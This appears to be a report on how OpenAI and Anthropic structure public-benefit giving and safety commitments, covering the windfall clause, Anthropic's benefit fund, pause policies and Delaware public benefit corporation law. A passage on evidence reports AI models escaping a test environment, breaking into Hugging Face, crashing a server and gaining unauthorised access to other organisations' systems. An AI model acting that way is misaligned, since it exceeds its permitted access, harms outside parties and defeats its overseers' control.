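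Not For Private Gain also asks whether some of the Foundation's spending replaces money that OpenAI's business would have spent anyway. In June the Foundation became a founding partner of RAISE US, an organisation that helps American workers adapt to AI. Amazon, Anthropic and Microsoft appeared to contribute from their businesses instead. If OpenAI's business would otherwise have paid, the Foundation's payment saved the company money and gave the public nothing extra.

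The Foundation's right to appoint OpenAI's directors comes from a separate class of stock, so it could in principle sell much of its ordinary shares and still appoint them.

### The windfall clause

A windfall clause is a company's promise to give away a rising share of its profits if they become extremely large. O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019) proposed in *The Windfall Clause* that AI companies could sign one before any of them had a serious prospect of such profits. The money would go towards the common good, and especially towards people whom AI had harmed. It would be a kind of insurance for someone who had lost a job to automation, for example.

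The payment works like an income tax with bands. The bands depend on gross world product, the value of everything that the world's economies produce in a year, so that inflation and ordinary growth do not trigger the clause. O'Keefe and colleagues offered this schedule as a preliminary illustration:

| Annual profit as a share of gross world product | Share of the profit within that band that the company gives away |
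| --- | --- |
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

If P is the company's profit and W is gross world product, then for a profit between 1% and 10% of W the payment is

0.01 × (0.01W − 0.001W) + 0.20 × (P − 0.01W).

"The Windfall Clause" gives the example of a company that earns $5 trillion in profit in 2060, when gross world product is $268 trillion (both in 2010 dollars). The company owes nothing on the first $268 billion, 1% of the next $2,412 billion ($24.12 billion), and 20% of the remaining $2,320 billion ($464 billion). The total is $488.12 billion, a little under 10% of its profit. A 26% stake like the OpenAI Foundation's would carry a claim on $1.3 trillion of the same profit, so the clause demands much less.

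OpenAI and Anthropic would owe nothing today. Gross world product is roughly $117 trillion, so about the first $117 billion of a company's annual profit would be exempt. OpenAI runs at a loss, and Anthropic's entire revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion. Google's parent, Alphabet, earned about $132 billion in 2025, so it would already owe a small payment of about $150 million. Signing is meant to cost little. O'Keefe and colleagues supposed that a company in 2019 had a 1% chance of reaching $5 trillion in annual profit and would then owe $488 billion every year. Discounting at 10% a year, they put the expected cost at about $649 million, about 60% more than the largest corporate cash donor gave in 2015. The usual formula for a perpetual payment gives nearly $1 billion on the same assumptions, which a large company could still afford.

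This also addresses a legal worry about whether directors may promise so much, because courts judge a corporate gift by what the directors could expect when they made it. O'Keefe and colleagues compare the clause with the stock options that Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg in 2005, when investors valued the company at about $100 million. The options eventually brought him more than $5.3 billion, which would have been absurd pay for such a small company, but nobody in 2005 expected them to be worth so much.

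A company could sign a clause at little cost and later owe $488 billion a year, which would give it an equally large incentive to look for a way out. O'Keefe and colleagues worry about loopholes and creative accounting, but say that careful drafting, monitoring and enforcement could deal with some of this. They concede that the clause alone probably cannot stop a company that deliberately ignores it.

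Someone with legal standing would have to enforce the contract, since "humanity" cannot go to court. The company could sign it with an independent charity that had the right to inspect the company's accounts and sue for the money. The charity would face an opponent earning almost 2% of the world's output, and it might need a government's help to collect.

Profit shifting is a more ordinary danger. A company could license its models cheaply to a related company that had not signed, so that the profit appeared there. It could also split itself up. In the 2060 example, five companies earning $1 trillion each would each owe 1% of their profit above $268 billion, or $7.3 billion. Together they would owe $36.6 billion, over 90% less than a single company would owe on the same $5 trillion of profit. A clause could prevent artificial splits by treating companies under common control as one. The schedule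 would still collect little from a very large windfall if several real competitors shared it, so it works best when one company dominates.

Sharing profits also affects competition, because a company that gives away $488 billion a year has that much less for computing power and research than a rival that never signed the clause. O'Keefe and colleagues list competitiveness as a requirement for a good schedule. Theirs takes almost nothing until profits are huge, and it always leaves the company at least half of each extra dollar, so it still gains from growing. That protects a young company that is catching up but does less for a leader in a close race. The leading developers could agree that the clause takes effect only when all of them have signed, but a single refusal would then release the rest.

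Some people object that elected governments should tax such profits and decide how to spend them. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that taxation might be better overall, but they answer that a clause needs the consent of a few companies instead of a political majority, that companies could owe less under it if their taxes were high, and that the money could be spent in other countries. A government answers mainly to its own voters, while a clause could name the world's poorest people as beneficiaries from the start.

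### Anthropic's public benefit fund and its founders' pledges

Like the windfall clause, Anthropic's arrangement sets aside a share that can grow with the company. A month before its listing, the company announced a Public Benefit Fund that would start with 5% of its stock. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) explains that the board may add another 2% for every 50% increase in the company's value above a baseline. The fund might make large donations to nonprofits or pay "specific populations" directly, such as workers whom AI has harmed. It may not use its Anthropic shares for lobbying or political giving.

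*'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) puts the initial contribution at 846.8 million shares, worth about $74 billion on November 23, 2026. The news site TechCrunch reported that the baseline was the offer price of $83, which would put the first increase at about $124.50 a share. Anthropic had not yet explained how the later steps would be calculated. If each step is another 50% of the original price, a tenfold rise in the share price would contain 18 steps, and the fund could grow to 41% of the company. If each step is 50% above the previous one, the same rise would contain only five, and the fund could grow to 15%. The board may decide to add nothing in either case.

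The fund is a limited liability company that Anthropic wholly owns. Anthropic chose this form over a charity so that it could move more freely between different kinds of giving. A charity would have protected outsiders more, because shares given to an independent charity leave the company for good, and an attorney general can act if the charity misuses them. Shares held by a wholly owned fund remain under the company's control, so the company's other stockholders don't really give anything up until the fund gives something to an outsider.

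It is also unclear who will choose the recipients. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Leaves Governance Open in 5% Share Fund Plan Ahead of IPO* (2026) noted three days after the announcement that the company had named neither an overseer nor beneficiaries. After the listing, Canelakes reported that Anthropic had promised more information on the fund's governance in the coming months but had set no timetable for payments. Unless the fund's rules give the decision to someone else, Anthropic will make it as the owner, which in practice means its board will. Trustees without a financial stake elect most of the board. This offers some reassurance, but the people the money is for did not choose those trustees.

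The seven co-founders have separately promised to give away 80% of their own shares. At the offer price, the promised shares were worth $112 billion, more than the fund or any other part of Anthropic's planned giving. The prospectus calls the pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, so the founders may change their minds, and they have not decided when or to whom they will give. Sataua (2026), in *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*, found that a founder could give away 98% of the shares they held at the listing and still help direct the controlling vote. That may be useful, because a founder need not keep a fortune to protect the mission, but it also means that the largest proposed transfer of ownership would transfer hardly any power.

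Employees' gifts come between the fund and the founders' pledges. About half of Anthropic's staff have promised shares to charity, and the company adds three shares for each one pledged by longer-serving employees and one for each pledged by newer employees. TechCrunch estimated the employees' part at $23 billion and the company's at about $53 billion, at $95 a share. Most of these shares cannot be transferred before the spring of 2027. Many will then go into donor-advised funds, which are accounts at a charity from which the donor recommends grants. These funds have no deadline for paying anything out.

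Anthropic told reporters that a total of roughly 20% of its shares would go to the "public good" (ABC News, *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to a new 'public benefit' fund*, 2026). The seven founders own about 10% of the company, so the 80% of their holding that they have pledged makes up about 8 of those 20 percentage points. They could withdraw that part without asking anyone. The fund's 5 points are more secure because the shares have already been transferred, but the company still controls the fund.

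### A stake for the US government

OpenAI has also proposed giving shares to a government. In July 2026 the Financial Times reported that Altman wanted the leading AI companies to each give 5% of their stock to a US sovereign fund, a state-owned investment fund (cited by Moon, 2026, in Engadget). The Irish Times' *OpenAI proposes handing Trump administration 5% stake* (2026) described the talks as early. Altman has argued that a financial stake for the public is the best way to share the gains from AI. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Proposes Handing Over Up To 5% Stake To US Government* described a version in which OpenAI would donate between 1% and 5% of its stock to start a Public Wealth Fund, which would pass its returns on to American citizens.

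Public stakes in AI companies would give each person a modest sum. *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%* (Stan, 2026) put OpenAI's value at $850 billion in June. A 5% stake would then be worth $42.5 billion, or about $125 for each of roughly 340 million Americans. If the fund paid out 4% of its value each year, each person would receive $5 a year. The 50% stake that Senator Sanders wants would be worth $1,250 per person and pay $50 a year at the same rate. Stakes in several companies would add to these sums, which would also grow if the companies did, but at present values none of them would replace a lost wage. Stan also noted that no legal mechanism for such public stakes existed.

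The OpenAI Foundation would lose much more if the government's shares came from its own holdings than if OpenAI issued new ones. If OpenAI issued new shares, every existing owner's stake would shrink by a twentieth, and the Foundation would fall from 26% to 24.7%, a loss of about $11 billion at the June valuation. If the Foundation handed over its own shares, it would fall to 21% and lose the full $42.5 billion, while Microsoft and the other investors would lose nothing. Not For Private Gain raised this second possibility in September and reported that OpenAI had not said which arrangement it intended. Under the second arrangement, property already dedicated to all of humanity would go to the citizens of one country.

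Abdullahi (2026) points out in *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says* that a government that owns part of a company has a financial conflict of interest in regulating it. If a safety rule cut OpenAI's value by 10%, a 5% public stake would lose $4.25 billion. This objection is easy to overstate, since a government that taxes profits at 21% already gains more from a company's success than a 5% shareholder does. Still, officials can see a stake lose value the day after they announce a rule, while lost tax revenue is much less visible.

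### People outside rich countries

Very little of the money has gone outside the United States so far. The OpenAI Foundation's first 208 grants all went to American organisations. Anthropic's smaller gifts include $50 million for nonprofits in the San Francisco Bay Area. The Public Wealth Fund would pay American citizens. Not For Private Gain lists, among the terms of the agreement with California's attorney general, that the Foundation holds its charitable assets in California for the benefit of Californians. A state official has good reason to ask for that, but it fits awkwardly with a mission that covers all of humanity.

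The legal forms don't require this. The profit cap would have sent its surplus to a charity with a worldwide mission, and the Foundation and Anthropic's fund are both free to give abroad. O'Keefe and colleagues thought a main advantage of the windfall clause over most taxes was that it could pay across borders. They expected this to make rivalry between countries less hostile and to achieve more per dollar, since the same sum buys more for a poor person than for a rich one.

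The choice of recipients matters so much because the payments would be small if everyone received them. If the company in the 2060 example divided its $488 billion equally among ten billion people, each would receive about $49 a year, which most people in rich countries would barely notice. If it divided the money among the poorest billion instead, each would receive $488, enough to raise the income of someone living on $3 a day by almost half.

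The technology crosses borders more easily than money does. Anyone with an internet connection can use a free chatbot as soon as the company offers it in their country. The Foundation's programme for curing diseases could also do more for poor countries than its community grants, even if it funds only American laboratories, because anyone can use a published discovery. But as in the earlier example of the $100,000 treatment, the benefit would depend on who owned the patent and what they charged. A grant-maker can settle that in advance by making a low price in poor countries a condition of its grants.

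A say in decisions has been shared least widely. People in Kenya or Bangladesh can buy Anthropic's listed voting shares if they can afford them, but the founders' single share outvotes all the listed shares combined. Their governments can regulate what OpenAI and Anthropic sell in their countries, but have no part in choosing either company's directors or the people who will decide which causes and countries receive the money.

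## What putting safety first would require

Developers word their promises about safety as loosely as their promises about broad benefit. A company that claims to put "safety first" could mean any of three things, which can lead to opposite decisions.

An AI developer may treat safety as one interest among several and weigh it against profit and usefulness. It may treat safety as a limit, refusing any plan whose risk exceeds a fixed level and choosing freely among the rest. Or it may give safety strict priority, so that even a tiny reduction in risk outweighs any amount of money, and other aims matter only when choosing between equally safe plans.

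### One release decision

Suppose a company has finished a model that might help someone cause a catastrophe. Further safety work would make this less likely, but rivals would take some of its business in the meantime. The numbers are invented.

| Option | Profit | Chance of catastrophe |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Release now | $10 billion | 1 in 1,000 |
| Release after six months of safety work | $6 billion | 1 in 10,000 |
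| Release after two years of safety work | $1 billion | 1 in 100,000 |
| Never release | $0 | 0 |

Directors who balance have to put a dollar value on the catastrophe. If they put it at $2 trillion, releasing now has an expected value of $8 billion (10 − 2) and waiting six months has an expected value of $5.8 billion (6 − 0.2), so they release now. At any value above about $4.4 trillion they would wait at least six months, and above $100 trillion they would never release the model. Directors who balance can therefore be very cautious, but their decision depends on a value they choose themselves, and a low one suits their stockholders. The PBC form itself imposes only a duty to balance on Anthropic, although Anthropic told investors that the form was "consistent with our commitment" to AI safety.

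A limit of 1 in 5,000 rules out an immediate release, however large the profit. The company waits six months and then releases, because a limit gives it no reason to reduce the risk further.

Under strict priority, the company never releases the model (the last row of the table), because each delay lowers the risk a little more and no profit can make up for the difference. The same would be true of every later model, since no test can show that the chance of catastrophe is exactly zero. Airlines also say that safety comes first, but they accept some risk by flying. In practice, "safety first" has to mean either a limit on risk or a balance that gives safety a very heavy weight.

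The table counts only the risk from this company's own model. If customers would otherwise go to a careless rival, withholding the model might leave the world in more danger, and a rule that strictly puts the world's safety first could then require releasing it. So even the strictest rule can permit almost anything if the directors are pessimistic enough about their rivals.

Limits are also hard to apply in practice, because someone has to measure the risk. When Anthropic (2026) rewrote its safety policy, it explained that its models had come close to some danger thresholds and no one could tell whether they had crossed them. The models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but this didn't show that the risk was high either. Anthropic then supported a long laboratory trial, and the results were still ambiguous.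 Such studies also take so long that more powerful models exist by the time they finish.

### OpenAI's promise to stop and assist

In its Charter, a 2018 statement of principles, OpenAI commits to stop competing with and start assisting a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" if that project comes close to building artificial general intelligence first. OpenAI fears that the last stage of development could become a race that leaves no time for safety precautions. If its nearest rival joined it, the leading project could slow down with less risk of being overtaken.

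In that one situation, OpenAI would put safety ahead of its whole commercial position. The Charter says the details will depend on the case, but that a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

Almost every term in the promise leaves room for dispute. The Charter does not define "value-aligned" or "safety-conscious", and it names nobody to estimate the rival's chances, so OpenAI would presumably judge for itself. The rival must also be on course to succeed before OpenAI does, so OpenAI never has to stop while it believes it is ahead. Altman's forecast that OpenAI would have such a system by the end of 2026 suggests that the period the promise was written for has arrived, but it also gives OpenAI a reason to think it will get there first. Even if a rival were clearly ahead, OpenAI could decide that the rival was not careful enough to deserve help.

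The Charter also encourages OpenAI to compete, saying that it "must be on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" to influence how AI affects society because advocacy alone would not be enough. The two principles are compatible if OpenAI competes hard until the trigger and then stops. But a company that has spent years and many billions of dollars on competing will find stopping much harder, which is another example of time inconsistency.

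The 2025 restructuring kept the promise, but in a weak form. According to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), the attorneys general required the new PBC to adopt the Charter as the principles it will use to carry out its mission. A lawyer in the Delaware office called this one of the "key concessions". But the promise is not in the PBC's certificate of incorporation, and Not For Private Gain concludes that it can't legally bind the company unless it is.

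In April 2026 OpenAI published new principles, in which Euronews (2026) found no mention of stepping aside for another project. Altman wrote that the answer to the temptations of such powerful technology was to share it broadly, so that nobody controls it alone. The remedy in the Charter is different, since under it one careful project may lead and the others are asked to help. In September, Not For Private Gain reported that the promise to step aside was still in the Charter on OpenAI's website, and asked whether the company remained committed to it and how it had prepared.

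### The mission-only rule

The charter of OpenAI Group, the public benefit corporation that runs the business, has legal force. On "safety and security issues", it requires directors to consider only the mission, and not the financial interests of stockholders. On all other matters, they balance stockholders' interests with the mission and the interests of people the company affects, as the directors of any public benefit corporation do.

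This comes closer to strict priority than anything else in either company's charter, but it puts the mission first, and the mission's wording no longer mentions safety. Willison (2026), in *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement*, compared successive versions and found that the 2024 revision had cut several sentences down to the single aim of benefiting all of humanity. Gioino (2026), in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, highlighted the removal of the word "safely".

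A director who follows the rule may therefore still favour speed. Suppose the users of the model in the table would gain $20 billion from an immediate release and $12 billion from a release six months later. The director ignores profit and again puts the loss from a catastrophe at $2 trillion. After subtracting the expected loss, releasing now is worth $18 billion to humanity (20 − 2) and waiting is worth $11.8 billion (12 − 0.2), so the director still chooses to release now, as when the stockholders' profit counted.

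Revenue can also matter as a means to the mission. A director who believes that OpenAI must stay at the cutting edge to fulfil its mission, and needs revenue to stay there, could conclude that delaying a profitable model would harm the mission. Not For Private Gain points to a further incentive for the charity, the Foundation, whose warrant rewards a tenfold rise in the share price only if it comes within 15 years. This deadline could bias the Foundation's own safety committee towards speed.

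Nobody outside OpenAI knows exactly which decisions the rule covers. The attorneys general's definition includes everything that members of the Safety and Security Committee do or decide, but the word "include" means it may cover other decisions too. The rule's scope also depends partly on what the committee may decide. The committee's powers must match its practice before the restructuring. A document from September 2024 apparently describes that practice, but OpenAI has not published it.

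The rule almost certainly covers a decision to release a model. It is less clear whether the rule covers the start of a large training run, the share of computing power that goes to safety research, or a contract with the military. Not For Private Gain calls it unfortunate that the rule does not explicitly cover lobbying, where the company's commercial interests could also conflict with the mission. It has listed OpenAI as "potentially noncompliant" with the rule, but compliance is hard to judge while the rule's scope remains private.

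### The argument for staying at the frontier

Both OpenAI and Anthropic have a reply to anyone who asks why they build a technology that they consider dangerous. Set out in steps, it runs as follows:

1. Several companies will develop very powerful AI whether or not any one of them stops.
2. If a careful developer stops alone, the others continue, so dangerous systems arrive at almost the same time.
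3. A developer that stops loses revenue, staff, access to the most advanced models and the attention of governments.
4. While it has these things, it can use them to make the whole industry safer.
5. This gain in safety is greater than the danger that the developer adds by taking part.
6. It should therefore stay at the frontier.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's safety framework, says that if one developer paused and others did not, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The policy adds that this situation has not yet arisen but looks likely enough to prepare for. Semafor reported that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind have suggested that no single company can slow down without help from regulators.

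Some evidence supports the fourth step. Anthropic published the first version of its framework in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar ones within months. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund count 11 other companies that have followed and note that these frameworks served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. A company with no advanced models of its own would probably have had less influence.

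The fifth step is the weakest. A developer lowers the risk through its influence, but raises it through its own models and by making its rivals hurry. Call these amounts s, m and r. Staying at the frontier makes the world safer only if

s > m + r.

Suppose the risk of catastrophe would be 10% if a developer stopped building AI. If it continues, its influence lowers the risk by 2 percentage points and its own models raise it by 1. Continuing is then the right choice if competition with the developer adds only half a point, for a total of 9.5%, but it makes catastrophe more likely if competition adds 2 points, for a total of 11%. Nobody has measured any of these quantities, and the people who estimate them usually work for the company and own its shares.

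Critics also object that every competitor can use the same argument, since each can sincerely believe it is more careful than the rest, though they cannot all be right. Jacob Coxon, who did research at both OpenAI and Anthropic over three years, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and said publicly that the two companies cared more about beating each other than about safety (Fortune, 2026). He said people at Anthropic understood the danger but felt they had to compete because they trusted nobody else to be careful (City AM's *Anthropic researcher quits as colleague warns AI could 'kill all humans'*). Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic because they were worried about OpenAI, and the two companies now compete.

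The argument against stopping alone can be right for each developer and still lead to a bad result. Suppose the risk is 10% if three developers race. If one stops, the risk rises to 11% because the remaining two are more careless. If all three stop, it falls to 3%. Each developer is right not to stop alone, but the risk then stays at 10% when it could have been 3%.

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compared the competition between AI labs to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other does. The comparison fits companies that mainly want profit, since they would gain even more from racing if their rivals stopped. Developers that mainly want safety would gladly stop if they had good evidence that the others had stopped too. A company's argument that competition forces it to keep racing is therefore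 most convincing if the company offers to stop under that condition and works for rules that would bind everyone.

### Anthropic's changed pause commitment

Until February 2026, Anthropic's framework set a limit by defining levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each one required. The original text, quoted by PC Gamer, required the company to pause training temporarily if its progress "outstrips our ability to comply with the necessary safety procedures".

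The limit always had an exception. The first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless "bad actor" being about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version widened the exception considerably, letting Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer had passed a danger threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protections. The wider exception appeared in a footnote, and Williams and Freund observe that Anthropic did not correct the widespread impression that its commitment was binding.

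Version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026, dropped the commitment to pause. Anthropic gave three main reasons. Its tests could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold. The political climate in the United States had turned against regulation, so other companies would not have to follow. And the strictest safeguards might be impossible for one company to achieve, since the research institute RAND had described security against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible". Williams and Freund add a fourth reason, that the old rules gave Anthropic an incentive not to admit that a model was dangerous, since doing so could trigger a very expensive pause.

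Anthropic's new policy keeps the existing safeguards. It also requires regular risk reports and a public list of safety goals, which the company says are not "hard commitments". Its promise to delay now depends on what competitors do. The promise applies to a model that could replace the company's whole research staff at a competitive cost, or that dramatically speeds up AI progress.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
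| --- | --- |
| It has such a model, or soon will, and clear evidence shows that no competitor is close | Delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, for as long as it has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures | Match or exceed those measures, and delay if necessary |
| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |
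| A careless competitor is level or close behind | No promise to delay, although Anthropic "would strongly consider pausing" |

Anthropic would lose the most by pausing in the last situation, and there it has kept its freedom not to pause. The policy's aim has also changed from keeping risks "below acceptable levels" in earlier versions to making sure that "the benefits of our models exceed their costs" in the current introduction. Anthropic has largely moved from limiting risk to weighing it against benefits, though a limit still applies when competitors are weak or careful.

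Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to view it more favourably. They had already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they think an honest description of the constraints is better than a promise the company would not keep. They still worry that Anthropic is now more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, and that other companies will weaken their frameworks without adding anything in return. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz reported that many close observers believed Anthropic had broken its commitments, and that some had concluded that no laboratory's safety promises were worth anything.

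Anthropic's chief executive and the official responsible for the policy propose changes to it, and the board approves them after consulting the trust. This process allowed Anthropic's leaders to remove the limit in February, before it had ever forced them to pause.

### Pacing the frontier

In the months after this change, Anthropic's leaders argued publicly for a joint slowdown. In a June 4 post, the company argued that the world would benefit from having "the option to slow or temporarily pause" the most advanced AI development (Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*). Its main concern was recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design their own successors with little human help. It also warned that if only one company stopped, its rivals would race ahead (TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic calls for pause of global AI development*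 (2026)). In July more than 1,000 AI workers, including Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei and co-founder Jared Kaplan, backed an international effort to develop ways of slowing down.

Developers that agree to slow down together need a way to check that the others are keeping to the agreement. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed that laboratories publish how much of their AI research is done by AI, how they divide their computing power, and how well people oversee the AI's actions. Anthropic also planned to give outside evaluators the same kind of access its internal risk teams have.

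An early attempt showed how difficult this will be. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI, examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. METR could state its main conclusions about risk in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic removed most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. The company wanted to withhold information that could help other developers move faster. That is a reasonable safety concern, but the secrecy also stops competitors from seeing how far along Anthropic is. If every developer does the same, none will have the "clear evidence" about its rivals that Anthropic's promises to delay depend on.

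In November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested common limits that each laboratory could adopt for itself. A laboratory would promise not to pass a certain level of capability until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. One measure of that level would be pretraining loss, which shows how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the idea and published Anthropic's figures, but warned that pretraining loss has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. It does not depend on the later stage of training, in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems, so a company could stay within the limit and still make its models much more capable.

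Neither company has promised to slow down alone. Mowshowitz concluded from Anthropic's prospectus that the company would bring in the outside evaluators on its own but would accept the rest only if the whole industry did. In the same filing, Anthropic presents AI that improves AI as the core of its business plan and warns that it will lose to its rivals without such AI.

### The Center for AI Safety's statement

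The day before Anthropic's shares began trading in November 2026, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. It calls Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accuses the company of racing to build self-improving AI first while warning that such AI could escape human control. It also accuses Anthropic of quietly weakening its safety pledges, lobbying for regulation that serves its interests, and using its reputation for safety to attract investors and staff. The organisers counted more than 1,000 signatories within a week (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #86*).

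The signatories want very different things. They include Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute and has long warned about advanced AI, and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to develop AI as fast as possible. The economist Oliver Hart, who helped develop the theory of amoral drift, also signed. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, said they were united by alarm at any company that "convinces itself its own dominance is the greater good" (Constantin (2026), in *'Not a safe AI company'*). They were objecting to the fifth step of the competition argument, in which the company itself decides that its influence does more good than harm.

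Some of the charges are stronger than others. Anthropic did weaken its pledges, but "quietly" hardly describes the February change, which the company announced and explained at length the same day. The charge of racing is hard to deny, since Anthropic told investors that it needs self-improving AI to compete. The company's existing defence is that others would build the technology anyway. Kaplan's article two weeks later also drew a narrower line than the statement does. He wrote that "we must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight", which leaves Anthropic free to pursue self-improvement as long as people oversee it.

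The charge about lobbying matters most to the competition argument. The Center for AI Safety says that Anthropic worked to weaken AI safety bills, while City AM notes that the company's senior leaders have pushed for more government oversight. Both could be true if they concern different bills. Williams and Freund, who largely accept Anthropic's reasoning, think it has done less to obtain stronger regulation than that reasoning requires.

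### What would count as evidence

Safety research and careful testing are poor evidence that a company puts safety first, because a company interested only in money would do a good deal of both to avoid lawsuits and keep its customers. Better evidence is very costly conduct that such a company would probably have avoided.

Delays can be evidence of this kind if outsiders know why the company delayed and what it gave up by doing so. OpenAI's safety committee has formally asked for two delays, but the public knows little about either. OpenAI's best-known pause came in the summer of 2026, after its models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Altman said the breach had forced the company to pause its own training. OpenAI restarted its largest training run on August 28.

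Events in the weeks before the pause weaken this evidence considerably. On June 27, OpenAI's staff linked suspicious activity to the test but advised that stopping it "was not required". After AI agents crashed an internal server on July 4, the company repaired the fault and resumed its cybersecurity tests three days later. It paused only once the damage had reached another company, when almost any business would have had legal and commercial reasons to stop. Anthropic and Meta had similar accidents, in which their models also gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems.

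Refusing business can be more convincing. In early 2026 Anthropic told the US Department of Defense that it did not want its AI deciding to kill without human oversight. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth responded by designating the company a supply-chain risk, which can cost a supplier far more than a single contract (Techdirt's *Anthropic's Statement To The 'Department Of War' Reads Like A Hostage Note* (2026)). The refusal may have pleased some customers and employees, but a company that cared only about money would probably have given in to such a powerful customer.

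Anthropic refused one use of its technology, not military work in general. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) lists it with OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta among the companies that once banned military uses and now seek defence partnerships. The case also reveals little about whether Anthropic would delay a more capable model. It gave up its commitment to pause around the time it held firm against the Pentagon, so the company can be strict about how customers use its models without being strict about how fast it builds them.

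The same index gave failing grades to xAI, the Chinese developer DeepSeek and the French company Mistral, and rated OpenAI best at assessing risks. Mistral replied that the method penalises companies that publish their models for others to adapt (Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026)). Such grades help readers compare safety practices, but a company can earn a good one without giving up a profitable release.

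Between crises, the most useful evidence of whether a company puts safety first may be how much staff and computing power it devotes to safety research, because it can't use those same computing hours to build a stronger model or sell them to customers. A single year's figure could still mislead, since companies can relabel ordinary product work as safety research. Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic could commit to a minimum level of staffing or investment for its safety goals. Outsiders could check every year whether the company had kept such a promise, without waiting until it developed a dangerous model.

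## Public benefit corporations and the duty to balance

Anthropic and OpenAI's operating company are both Delaware public benefit corporations (PBCs), so the same statute, sections 361 to 368 of the state's General Corporation Law, governs how their directors weigh safety against profit. It took effect in August 2013, three years after Maryland passed the first such law in the United States. Dammann (2024), in *Publicly Traded Public Benefit Corporations*, counted 42 states with such a law by the end of 2023, but every PBC that had ever been publicly traded was incorporated in Delaware.

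Ordinary company law applies to a PBC wherever the eight sections do not add something or change a rule.

### What the directors must do

To form a PBC, founders must state in the company's certificate of incorporation that it is one, and name at least one specific public benefit. Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* defines a public benefit as a positive effect, or a reduction of negative effects, on any group or interest other than stockholders in their capacity as stockholders. The effect can be artistic, medical, economic or technological, among many other kinds. Vital Farms, which sells eggs and butter, chose the ethical treatment of animals and openness about its supply chain. No official checks whether the chosen benefit is ambitious or measurable, so a company can just as easily choose "the long-term benefit of humanity", although it is much harder to tell whether a company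 has neglected that than whether it has neglected animal welfare.

Section 365 requires a board to balance the public benefit, the stockholders' interests and the interests of the people the company affects, but it does not weight or rank them. Suppose an AI company can launch a model now and earn $3 billion, or test it for three more months and earn $2 billion. The statute does not specify how much extra safety would justify giving up $1 billion, so one board could launch, another could wait, and both could have balanced properly.

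A stockholder who challenges either choice will find it hard to win. A director satisfies the duty to balance if the decision was informed and disinterested, and was not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". The board that launched early would meet this standard if it had read the test results and considered the safety team's answer. A board that never asked for the results might fail it, and so might a director who stood to earn a private fee from the launch. Owning shares does not by itself create a conflict of interest, so a director with $1 billion of the company's stock can normally vote for the early launch.

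Directors who fail the standard will seldom owe damages. Most Delaware companies have a charter clause that frees directors from damages for careless decisions, though such a clause cannot cover bad faith or disloyalty. Under section 365, a failure to balance counts as neither, unless the director had a conflict of interest or the charter provides otherwise. Dammann adds that neglecting a public benefit often costs the stockholders nothing, so they have no loss to recover. A court could still order a board to stop or reconsider.

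At least once every two years, the company must send its stockholders a statement on how it has promoted the public benefit and the interests of the people it affects. The statement must include the objectives and standards the board has set, factual information based on those standards, and the board's own assessment of how well the company did. Delaware does not require the company to publish the statement or have an outsider check it, but a company's charter or bylaws can require both. The lack of a publication requirement also makes it hard for researchers to study how well Delaware PBCs report. J. Haskell Murray, a legal scholar who examined early benefit reports in 2015, argued for stricter reporting rules.

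### Who can sue

The people a PBC promises to help cannot sue it for breaking the promise. Section 365 rules out any duty from directors to a person on account of that person's interest in the public benefit. Dammann gives the example of a company whose stated benefit is economic development in a particular city. If the company ignores the city, the city has no claim. In the same way, someone whom an Anthropic model injured could sue over the injury under ordinary law, but could not sue Anthropic for neglecting humanity's long-term benefit. (OpenAI's attorneys general have separate powers, which come from charity law and the restructuring agreements.)

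Stockholders can sue if they own enough. At an unlisted company the plaintiffs must together hold at least 2% of the shares. At a company on a national stock exchange they need the smaller of 2% and $2 million worth, so for a listed company worth V dollars the threshold is

min(0.02 × V, $2,000,000).

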